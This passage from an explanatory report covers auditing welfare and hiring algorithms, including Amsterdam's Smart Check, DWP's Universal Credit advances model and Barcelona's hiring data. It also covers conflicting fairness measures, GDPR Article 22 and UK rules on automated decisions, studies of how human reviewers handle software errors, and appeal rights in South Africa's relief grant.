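Age mattered too. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women reached a shortlist. The data included no one aged 55 and over, though this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach them or screened them out, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. An auditor who looked only at error rates among the people in the data would not have noticed that this group was missing.

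The audit cannot show what caused the gaps. The data did not include candidates' qualifications or experience, and 24% of records did not state the person's gender. The platform let analysts filter by sex and age, but they kept no record of their search terms. The supplier withheld its matching logic and any fairness tests it had run. The gaps could therefore come from the platform, the analysts, the employers' requirements or differences between the candidates.

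The statistical tests probably also overstate how certain the gaps are, because they assume that entries are independent when the same candidate can appear in many of them. DWP avoided this problem in its own analysis by randomly choosing one request per claimant. Galdón-Clavell is more cautious about the smallest groups. Non-binary candidates reached a shortlist less than a third as often as men, but the data included only 285 of them.

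Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring with help from independent evaluators. Eticas, where Galdón-Clavell works, sells audits and could profit from that advice. The case for looking at each stage is still strong, because readers can see in the table what the overall hiring figures leave out.

### Fairness measures that conflict

Fairness between groups has at least three meanings. A system can wrongly flag the same share of correctly paid people in each group. Its flags can be equally likely to be correct for each group. It can also find the same share of each group's overpayments. When groups have different true rates of overpayment, no useful but imperfect system can meet all three standards.

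Suppose the agency overpays 10% of people in Group C and 2% of people in Group D. Its system finds half of the overpayments in each group and wrongly flags 4% of the correctly paid people in each:

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Overpaid | 1,000 | 200 |
| Overpaid and flagged | 500 (50%) | 100 (50%) |
| Correctly paid and flagged | 360 (4%) | 392 (4%) |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 42% | 80% |

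The system makes errors at the same rates in both groups, yet a flag is wrong 42% of the time in Group C and 80% of the time in Group D. Either of two changes would make flags equally reliable, but would also make the groups' error rates unequal. The agency could reduce the false positives in Group D from 392 to 72, so that it wrongly flagged 0.7% of correctly paid people there, compared with 4% in Group C. Or it could keep that rate at 4% in both groups and make flags in Group C less reliable, by finding only about 92 of that group's 1,000 overpayments.

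Amsterdam ran into this conflict when it built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for investigation. These are the results of its first version, from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by an investigative newsroom:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
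| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the fourth. The figures imply that city staff judged about 47% of the Dutch applications in the data and 60% of the non-Dutch ones to be worth investigating. Because these rates differ so much, some conflict between the measures was unavoidable. The rates also depend on the staff's judgement, which may have been biased.

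The mathematics rules out meeting all the standards at once but not improving on several, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in concluding that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. In the earlier example, better earnings data would reduce wrong flags in both groups. An agency should look for such improvements before it accepts a trade-off.

When a trade-off remains, someone has to decide which error matters most. Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That is a reasonable choice when an investigation can mean demands for bank statements or a home visit. It is also a political choice, but elected politicians had little part in it. City council members learned of the project in the month its pilot was due to begin, according to Pulitzer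 Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam had seen an earlier model cause trouble in Rotterdam. Rotterdam had scored welfare recipients for fraud risk since 2018, according to van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), and told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Journalists obtained the model and its training data and found bias against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers. The Pulitzer Center credits their 2023 investigation with forcing the city to suspend the system, though *rotterdam risk score* says the city used it only until 2021.

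Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as their assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. It sent applications that scored above 0.56 to an investigator. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

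The training data had two weaknesses. Staff had labelled more than half of the cases as worth investigating, but in normal work they flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the labels were partly subjective.

In the first test, investigators rechecked applications that the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones. The city also tested its human caseworkers, which few public bodies do. The caseworkers instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

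To correct the model, the city changed how much each training case counted. It gave more weight to cases worth investigating among Western applicants and cases not worth investigating among non-Western applicants, and less weight to the rest. The gap by nationality almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew. The City of Amsterdam stated in the public algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and chose cases better than staff did.

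The 2023 pilot covered nearly 1,600 real applications and supported neither claim. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding cases worth investigating. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city set the threshold too low, which would explain why the model flagged too many applications but not why its bias reversed. Chance may have contributed. If the model had screened 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean about 98 women wrongly flagged, a difference that could arise by chance. Pulitzer Center says that a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says that the model replaced the staff's screening, which left the city unable to compare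 the two during the pilot.

The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consulting firm Deloitte. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, although he accepted that the city could not rule out that the model was discriminating. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the city went back to a manual process that it had found to be biased in its own tests.

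Critics had objected to the whole idea. The Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients, argued in 2022 that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that correcting the nationality bias could leave migrant women worse off. He asked why the city did not instead build a model to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

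The pilot results show the value of testing a model on live cases with a real option to stop, though they do not settle whether a government should score welfare applicants. Berkers's point is also right, but Amsterdam has only partly acted on it. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

### Britain's test of its advances model

DWP's fairness assessment of July 2025 uses two of these measures. For each group, it reports how often the model referred requests for a Universal Credit advance, and how often a caseworker then refused payment, which DWP counts as a correct referral. Both figures are relative to a comparison group, so 1 means the rates are the same.

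| Group | Compared with | Rate of referral | Share of referrals that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Couples | Single people | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The result for people aged 55 to 65 is clearly bad. The model referred them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and referrals of the older group were much less likely to be correct.

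Referrals were about as reliable for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, so the model passes on that measure. It fails Amsterdam's standard because non-UK nationals were at least 2.27 times as likely to be referred by mistake. DWP judged the two figures inconsistent and promised to retrain the model.

DWP treats a result as good when both figures are above 1 or both are below 1. This test is too weak. Couples pass it because both of their figures are below 1, yet the model referred them almost as often as single people, and its referrals of couples were only about a quarter as likely to be correct. That suggests a serious problem with how the model assesses couples.

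The figures also rely on caseworkers being right. If a caseworker wrongly refuses a legitimate request, the model's referral counts as correct. DWP adds that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so some of the fraudulent requests recorded under a nationality or age group may have come from people outside that group.

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination, partly because the delay was short and partly because it needed to control fraud. Assessing the second reason requires evidence of how much the model reduces fraud. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the model's correct flags led to about 2,300 refusals a year, equivalent to less than 0.2% of the 1.4 million advances that DWP paid in 2024-25. Some fraudsters may also have stopped applying, which the refusals figure would not show. DWP estimates total fraud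 and error in advances at between zero and £60 million, a range too wide to show how much of the problem remains. It credits the model with helping to more than halve the total.

Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an earlier internal analysis that found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports disparities in DWP's pilot models too. These findings are good reasons to investigate, but a statistically significant gap can be small, and a gap in referrals alone does not show how many referrals were mistaken.

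Researchers have warned that a model DWP is testing to select claims for review could disadvantage some claimants, according to International Business Times UK. DWP could respond to these warnings by publishing the trial's error rates for each group of claimants before it decides whether to adopt the model.

### When to repeat an audit

A new version of a model needs a new audit, as Amsterdam's experience with reweighting suggests. A model also needs a new audit when there is a new threshold, data source or benefit rule. The National Audit Office says that DWP must keep updating its fairness assessment because caseworkers' decisions feed back into the advances model.

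Results can also change when nobody has deliberately altered the system. In Barcelona, an audit of either 2017 or 2022 alone would have been misleading. Between those years, the gap between the shares of men and women who reached a shortlist narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points to 1.3, with no documented retraining. The overall share fell from about 18% to 9%, so the smaller gap may reflect tougher competition for places more than fairer treatment.

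An agency can run the same set of old cases through each new version of a system to see what the change in software did. It can also test a fresh random sample of current cases to see whether the system still suits the people it now covers. If the agency used only the old cases, it could miss a new type of job or a new group of claimants.

### What auditors need to see

The conclusions an auditor can draw depend on the access they have:

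| Access | What the auditor can test | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether changing one fact in an invented case changes the result | How often the system errs with real people |
| Real case data and outcomes | Error rates, overall and by group | Which part of the process causes the errors |
| The model, its code and thresholds | Which facts affect the score, and what a different threshold would do | How staff use the result |
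| Staff, internal documents and working practices | Whether officials follow the model, and which steps they do not record | What people choose not to mention |

Testing outputs alone is cheap, protects the supplier's secrets and can expose a crude fault, such as a score that changes with nationality, but it is not enough for a full audit. Galdón-Clavell cites Casper and colleagues (2024), who argue that rigorous audits also need access to the model's internals and to information about how the organisation developed and uses it. In Barcelona, real case data revealed the gaps, but nobody could explain them without the platform's matching logic or the analysts' search terms.

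Access to the model without data on results can also mislead an auditor. Britain's Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA) was satisfied that the advances model does not use nationality. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), it also concluded that the EU citizens it protects faced no increased risk of disadvantage, and closed the matter. The second conclusion does not follow from the first. DWP's fairness assessment, which the IMA had discussed with the department, showed that the model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals. The figure does not separate EU citizens from other foreign nationals, so the IMA would have needed results for EU citizens to support its conclusion.

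Auditors can test a system even when privacy law limits their access to case data. Amsterdam could not give Lighthouse Reports individual records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and returned totals for eight demographic characteristics, both before and after the model's reweighting. The journalists could then calculate fairness measures that the city had not chosen, and they found the problem with parents.

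The arrangement required trust, because the city could have supplied false numbers. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that it had, but the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. An agency could reduce both problems by saving the exact data and software used in every published test, and by letting an independent statistician run the auditor's code at the agency.

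## Human review of automated recommendations

Audits find patterns of error after a system has dealt with many people. Public bodies usually rely on an official to check what the software recommends and catch mistakes in individual cases before they do harm. Meaningful involvement by an official also generally removes the special rights that people have under EU and British data protection law against decisions that software makes alone.

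### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, a French law of 1978 barred courts from basing decisions that assessed a person's behaviour solely on automated processing, and a 1995 EU directive extended the principle to other decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR now gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects, as refusing a benefit does, or affects them "similarly significantly".

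Article 22 of the GDPR has three exceptions, which let software decide alone if a contract makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and protects the person's rights. Public bodies will usually need such a law, which must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and challenge the decision. European regulators said in 2017 that human involvement must be more than "a token review", so decisions still fall under Article 22 if an official approves every score.

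The EU Court of Justice closed another way around the rule in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score but withheld the factors behind it and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

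The court held that the score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused loans in almost all cases when the score was too low. Under SCHUFA's argument, nobody would have had to explain the score to the woman, because SCHUFA had not made the decision and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they never object.

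The ruling matters to governments because one public body often acts on another's score. If a municipality stopped benefits in nearly every case that a central agency rated as high risk, the rating would probably count as the decision, even if a municipal official signed each letter. The position is less clear when one agency both calculates and uses the score, because the court's reasoning relied partly on the score and the decision coming from separate organisations. A claimant would also need evidence of how often officials follow the score, which the agency holds.

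Withholding a payment during a check could itself be a solely automated decision, if the delay affects the claimant seriously enough. In the invented agency's record, the software withheld the claimant's payment on 3 March and an official first opened the case on 5 March, so no human took part in the decision to withhold it for those two days. The agency could avoid the problem by paying as normal until an official has looked at the flag.

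### Britain's rules since February 2026

Britain kept Article 22 of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

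Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision results from profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For other significant decisions, Article 22C lets software decide alone if the organisation has measures that:

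- give the person information about the decision
- let them make representations
- let them obtain human intervention
- let them contest the decision

Article 22D allows ministers, with Parliament's approval, to specify cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. They could use this power to rule out token checks or to accept weak ones as meaningful.

The same Act sets different tests for the police and the intelligence services:

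| Who decides | When the decision counts as automated | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU public body under the GDPR | It is based solely on automated processing | Prohibited unless an exception applies |
| Most UK public bodies | No meaningful human involvement | Allowed with the four safeguards, with tighter limits on sensitive data |
| UK police | No meaningful human involvement | Similar, but only for adverse effects. Police can withhold the safeguards, for example to protect an investigation, if a human reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable |
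| UK intelligence services | No opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence the decision | A right not to be subject to the decision, with exceptions |

The test for the intelligence services is the weakest, because an opportunity to intervene is enough even if nobody takes it.

Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that these rules leave a gap, because the Article 22C safeguards do not apply once a human is meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influenced the result. Suppose a model flags two claimants because of the same faulty bank data. Software alone refuses the first, who gets all four safeguards. An official reads the second claimant's file, accepts the model's recommendation and refuses him. He gets none of these safeguards, though he may still have an ordinary right of appeal.

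There is some logic in this if the human attention is good enough, because the second claimant has already had what the first must ask for. But he has almost no way to check its quality. Sinclair (2025), in *Struggling to combat the code*, writes that an agency's claim of meaningful oversight is "virtually impossible for a claimant to disprove", because the agency has the information. Sinclair found no British court decision in which anyone had successfully relied on the old Article 22.

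Organisations can also misjudge their own systems. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, spoke with 30 employers about recruitment software between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO concluded many were probably making solely automated decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that many of the employers had described their tools as decision support. Public bodies have the same incentive to describe their software this way, because decision support carries fewer duties.

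In March 2026, the ICO published draft guidance on the new rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. It must also prepare a statutory code of practice, which Burges Salmon expected later that year (*Automated decision-making*, 2026).

### The duty to inquire

British judges may be able to fill part of the gap with a rule from a 1976 dispute about schools. The council in Tameside, near Manchester, had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives. After an election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought this made the plan unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the original scheme.

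The minister lost in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. He knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without them. Lord Diplock's test, which *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* (2023) quotes, is whether the minister asked the right question and took "reasonable steps" to get the information needed to answer it.

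Huq argues that this duty covers software. An authority that relies on a recommendation should check the facts of the case and find out whether the system suits the task and how reliable it is. The more it relies on the system, the more it should find out. In a 2025 lecture to government lawyers, *AI and Public Law*, the Supreme Court judge Lord Sales similarly suggested that courts should examine whether the human decision-maker considered the system's accuracy in live use, the relevance of its inputs and the importance of anything it leaves out.

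In a large department, this duty makes most sense if it falls on the organisation, which has the test results and can ask whether the model is reliable for a particular age group. Caseworkers who check requests for Universal Credit advances cannot ask this, because they do not know which requests the model referred.

The dispute is over how strictly courts should enforce the duty. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that an authority mainly decides for itself how much to investigate. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. This is the ordinary standard of rationality, known as *Wednesbury* review after a 1947 case. Paul Craig, who wrote a standard textbook on administrative law, questions whether it is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks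 the existing standard is adequate, because information about a system's reliability may become so central that deciding without it is irrational.

Huq is persuasive about an agency that never tested its system, but Craig's doubt is stronger when an agency has run one weak test, because a court applying the ordinary standard might well accept that as enough. Sinclair also expects that rationality challenges to the outcome of a decision will rarely succeed. Courts are reluctant to second-guess large government programmes, and the Court of Appeal has stressed the "extraordinary complexity" of designing Universal Credit. Reviewing how an authority reached its decision is a more traditional role for judges, which favours challenges based on the duty to inquire.

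### Do people notice when the software is wrong?

Human review works only if reviewers can tell good recommendations from bad ones. Researchers distinguish automation bias, which is relying too much on a machine's output, from algorithm aversion, which is rejecting correct advice, but the same reviewer can do both.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. They help people apply for food stamps but do not decide the applications. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot. The researchers planted wrong suggestions so that the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%.

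Caseworkers working alone got 49% of the questions right. Those with the most accurate chatbots scored 27 percentage points higher. But on questions where the researchers had planted errors, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by 18 points, from 38%. On easy questions, which most caseworkers working alone could answer, it cut accuracy by about two-thirds, although only four of the planted errors were on easy questions.

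The caseworkers also rejected good advice, getting only 65% of the hard questions right even with a perfect chatbot. Their opinions of the chatbot's accuracy had a correlation of only 0.04 with its real accuracy. They could therefore benefit from a good system on average but could not protect a client from its mistakes.

Whether an error is harsh or generous may also affect how fully reviewers correct it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed education experts (1,339 teachers in Greece, according to Silicon Canals) identical student work with a deliberately wrong mark, labelled as coming from either a person or AI. In the harsh version, work that deserved an eight was given a five. The researchers measured how far the teachers' revised marks remained from the fair one. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged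 by teachers* reports that this gap was 22% larger under the AI label for harsh marks, while the label made no significant difference for generous ones. If benefits officials behave the same way, they will be slowest to correct the errors that hurt claimants. The 22% figure compares the two labels and does not show how often teachers left a wrong mark unchanged.

Other studies found that people resisted automated advice more than they deferred to it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The public followed wrong advice from an AI system in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. These percentages appear to be shares of all trials, including those with correct advice. If so, the public followed more than 9% of the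 wrong advice it received, and the cadets more than 3.9%.

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann and Fitzpatrick report that child welfare workers were unlikely to change their decisions to match a risk score, partly because the score lacked context. The workers did not object in principle to such tools.

Dutch experiments from before chatbots were common also found no general tendency to trust an algorithm more than a human expert. In one, the 904 participants followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group. A later experiment with 1,345 civil servants did not find that pattern, but it took place soon after a national scandal over childcare benefits, which may have made officials more careful.

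The results differ partly because the tasks differ. A child welfare worker knows the family, while a caseworker facing an unfamiliar rule may not know enough to check the chatbot's answer. Working conditions also matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Warnings may help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 93% of participants who had received a warning said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. The two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ significantly.

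### Ben Green's objection

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms and found two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies expect. Second, the promise of a human check makes faulty systems look acceptable, so agencies adopt software they could not otherwise defend and can blame the official who signed off on the decision when something goes wrong.

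This criticism applies to Article 22C, since a British agency that adds a human to the process has fewer duties to the claimant. The benefits department also says that humans make all payment decisions on advances, but this does little to address the evidence that its model refers some groups too often.

Human reviewers do catch errors. They rejected at least five of every six matches in the EU's airline passenger scheme in 2018 and 2019, and the authorities could otherwise have acted on those matches. Sales adds that officials can act as "safety-valves" in unusual cases, and that being heard by another person has value in itself. A claimant whose bus broke down before an appointment may need a person to consider the breakdown because the software has no field for it.

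These replies show that human review is worth having, but not that it makes a bad system acceptable. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before a democratic body approves it. He does not propose leaving the software to decide alone. The burden of proof should fall on the agency. If it cannot show that its reviewers catch errors, it should not use them to justify a less accurate model or less testing.

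### What review costs

The invented agency has 5,000 flags to review. Reviewing them takes about 833 hours at ten minutes each, or 5,000 hours at one hour each. If an official has 1,500 hours a year for casework, the short reviews require just over half of one official's time and the long ones require more than three full-time officials.

Ten minutes may be enough to see that a bank record belongs to someone else with the same name, but it is rarely enough to obtain a missing payslip and telephone the claimant. Officer 212, who stopped a payment after four minutes, would appear very efficient in a management report, because at that pace the officer would get through all 5,000 flags in about 333 hours.

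The agency can save time by using the short review only to clear people. Suppose that officials clear 2,000 flags after ten minutes and spend a further hour on each of the other 3,000:

| Method | Hours | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes for every flag | 833 | 0.6 |
| Ten minutes for every flag, then an hour for the 3,000 not cleared | 3,833 | 2.6 |
| One hour for every flag | 5,000 | 3.3 |

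Under the middle option, nobody loses money on the basis of a quick review alone. The agency will miss some overpayments among the people it clears quickly, so it should recheck a random sample of them. It should also include these costs in the case for buying the system. If it promises careful reviews, it should not base its forecast of savings on ten-minute ones.

### Telling review from signing off

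LOTI, a technology body for London's councils, says in *Humans in the lead* (2026) that human review must be timely, meaningful and competent. Sales suggests that reviewers need the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. An auditor can check most of these conditions. The same conditions matter when a claimant asks for human intervention after a solely automated decision.

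Reviewers' authority depends partly on what happens to staff who disagree with a recommendation. If an official can accept a flag with one click but needs a manager's approval to reject it, the agency has made it easier to agree. It could instead require a short written reason for either choice. Performance targets also need attention, because an official with a quota of six cases an hour has an average of ten minutes for each, even if the manual requires a longer review.

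The official also needs to see the evidence behind the flag and be able to consult other information. Officer 212, for example, never saw the claimant's letter about the joint account. Hiding the score and mixing flagged cases with others, as the benefits department does for advances, can discourage staff from simply agreeing with the software.

The override rate, which is the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, is easy to measure and easy to misread. The invented system is wrong in 4,000 of its 5,000 flags, so good reviewers should reject most of them. Three reviewers might produce these results if each handled all the flags:

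| Reviewer | Wrong flags rejected | Correct flags rejected | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with almost everything | 200 of 4,000 | 50 of 1,000 | 5% |
| Rejects four in five at random | 3,200 of 4,000 | 800 of 1,000 | 80% |
| Reads the files carefully | 3,900 of 4,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 80% |

A 5% override rate would be alarming here, but reasonable for a system whose flags were 95% correct. An 80% override rate could come from careful work or from guessing. The Los Angeles caseworkers said they followed the chatbot about 70% of the time, and how often they agreed with it did not vary significantly with its quality. An agency therefore needs to know which recommendations its reviewers reject as well as how many.

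Planted test cases can supply that information. The agency has experts agree on the answers to invented claims, then adds the claims to the normal caseload, much as the Los Angeles researchers planted wrong suggestions. The test cases should include correct flags as well as wrong ones. With 50 of each, the reviewer who guesses would reject about 40 wrong flags and 40 correct ones, while the careful reviewer would reject about 49 wrong flags and 5 correct ones. Some test cases should leave the decisive document off the first screen, to test whether staff look for it.

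A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch errors. If they reject 35 of 50 wrong flags, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%. The agency should tell staff that test cases exist and use the results mainly to improve training, time limits and screens, because reviewers who fear punishment may learn to spot the tests instead of the errors.

If reviewers miss most of the planted errors even with enough time and evidence, the agency has good reason to doubt that their involvement is meaningful. Until it fixes the problem, it should treat the decisions as solely automated and give claimants the Article 22C safeguards.

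## Notice, reasons, appeal and compensation

Reviewers miss some wrong flags, and the person who loses money is often the first to notice the mistake. She can correct it only if she can learn why it happened, answer with evidence, afford to wait and recover what she lost. In the invented example, officer 212 stopped the payment of a claimant who has £14,200 in an account she shares with her sister. Only half of that counts, so she is under the £10,000 limit, but she does not know that the payment was stopped because of her savings.

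### A notice that the claimant can answer

The agency might send her this letter:

> After a review of your circumstances, we have stopped your benefit because you no longer meet the conditions. You may appeal within one month.

The same letter would fit every claimant the agency refuses. She cannot tell whether the problem is her savings, her earnings or her household, so she does not know what to send. A better letter, sent before the agency stops the payment, might read:

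> On 3 March a computer program selected your claim for checking. Your bank reported on 1 March that your account ending 6021 held £14,200. The savings limit is £10,000, so we plan to stop your benefit on 2 April. If you share this account, we count only half the balance, and you would be under the limit. A statement showing both names is enough proof. You can post it, upload it or bring it to any office by 26 March. We have read your claim form and the bank's report. If you have sent us anything else about your savings, please tell us. We will keep paying you until an official has considered your reply. If we then stop your benefit, you can appeal to an independent tribunal and give it new evidence.

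A usable reason is specific enough for the person to disprove it if it is wrong. This notice gives the fact, its source and date, the rule, and what would change the result. The list of documents also lets her see that nobody read her letter of 12 February about the joint account. The notice leaves out her risk score of 0.23, which she would have no way to dispute. It gives fraudsters little help, since both savings rules are in the statute.

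*Case 2* (Zußner and Wang, 2026) compares how several legal systems would treat the fictional Ms Tramp, who is refused a licence to sell newspapers from a kiosk. The local authority refuses it after an AI program gives a negative opinion, and the only reason it gives her is the public interest. According to the paper, French law requires an administrative decision based on an algorithm to include an explicit statement that one was used, and the authority must explain the program's rules on request.

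An Austrian court would find the refusal unlawful for lack of reasons, even though Ms Tramp has no right to the source code. The authority could not fix this by giving its reasons during the appeal. Courts in China and the EU would probably reject late reasons too. This is a sound rule for automated decisions because an official who writes the reasons afterwards may be inventing a justification that had nothing to do with the program's result. The rule still lets the authority issue the same refusal again with a better explanation. Austria avoids that by having the court itself decide the licence application.

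### Explanations under EU law

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit as too low. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR requires. The court that had to enforce this finding asked the EU Court what Dun & Bradstreet must do to comply.

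According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a firm that assesses a customer's credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate for the firm to say to what extent different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that the firm must explain any discrepancy between the score it produced and the one it gave the customer.

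Explaining what would have changed the result is useful only if the agency picks a relevant change. Telling the invented claimant "You would have passed with £4,200 less" is accurate, but it might lead her to spend money she is entitled to keep. If the agency instead says "You would have passed if half the account belonged to someone else", she knows which fact to prove.

A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot rule out access in every case involving a trade secret. The company therefore no longer makes the final decision, but the person may still have to sue to get an answer.

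The GDPR right applies to solely automated decisions, as do the Article 22C safeguards in Britain. The EU AI Act's *Article 86* goes further, because it also covers decisions that an official takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the right has several limits:

- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
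- The system must be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and those for critical infrastructure do not count. Ms Tramp's kiosk licence would probably fall outside the list.
- EU or national law can make exceptions.
- The article applies only where no other EU law already provides the right.

The right's start date is also unclear. The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* generally applies the Act from 2 August 2026 and sets no later date for Article 86. But the rules that classify these systems as high-risk start only on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). A claimant could argue that she already has the right, and an agency could reply that no system is legally high-risk yet. Agencies with older systems may also argue that they have until August 2030 to comply.

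### South Africa's relief grant

A clear reason is of little use to someone who cannot challenge it. South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults aged 18 to 59 who cannot support themselves. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23. From April 2022 people could apply only online, and software checked their means by searching for their names in government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. It also checked with their banks how much money had entered their accounts that month. Anyone who received more than R624 failed, even if the money was a one-off gift or belonged to someone else.

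People could appeal within 90 days, again only online, but the regulations barred them from submitting anything they had not included in their application. The application form had no place for extra documents, so someone wrongly excluded because of an old student record had no way to prove that she had left the course.

Two campaign groups, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the regulations. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria largely agreed with them. Judge Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, found that:

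- the online-only rule unreasonably excluded people without smartphones, internet access or computer skills
- both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, and keeping them up to date was the government's job, not the applicants'
- the bank check was unfair because it ignored why money had arrived
- "income" meant regular money from work, business or investments, not every deposit

The judge also concluded that the government was using these barriers to save money by keeping eligible people out. He declared both automated checks invalid as the regulations defined them. His corrections included adding "or at the offices of the Agency" to the rule on applications and deleting "not" from the rule that applicants "may not" submit new evidence on appeal. The government had already conceded in court that its appeal process was too narrow.

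Even among approved applicants, between 10% and 15% went unpaid each month, and the judge ordered the grants agency to produce a plan to fix this within four months. He also ordered the government to plan increases in the grant and the income threshold.

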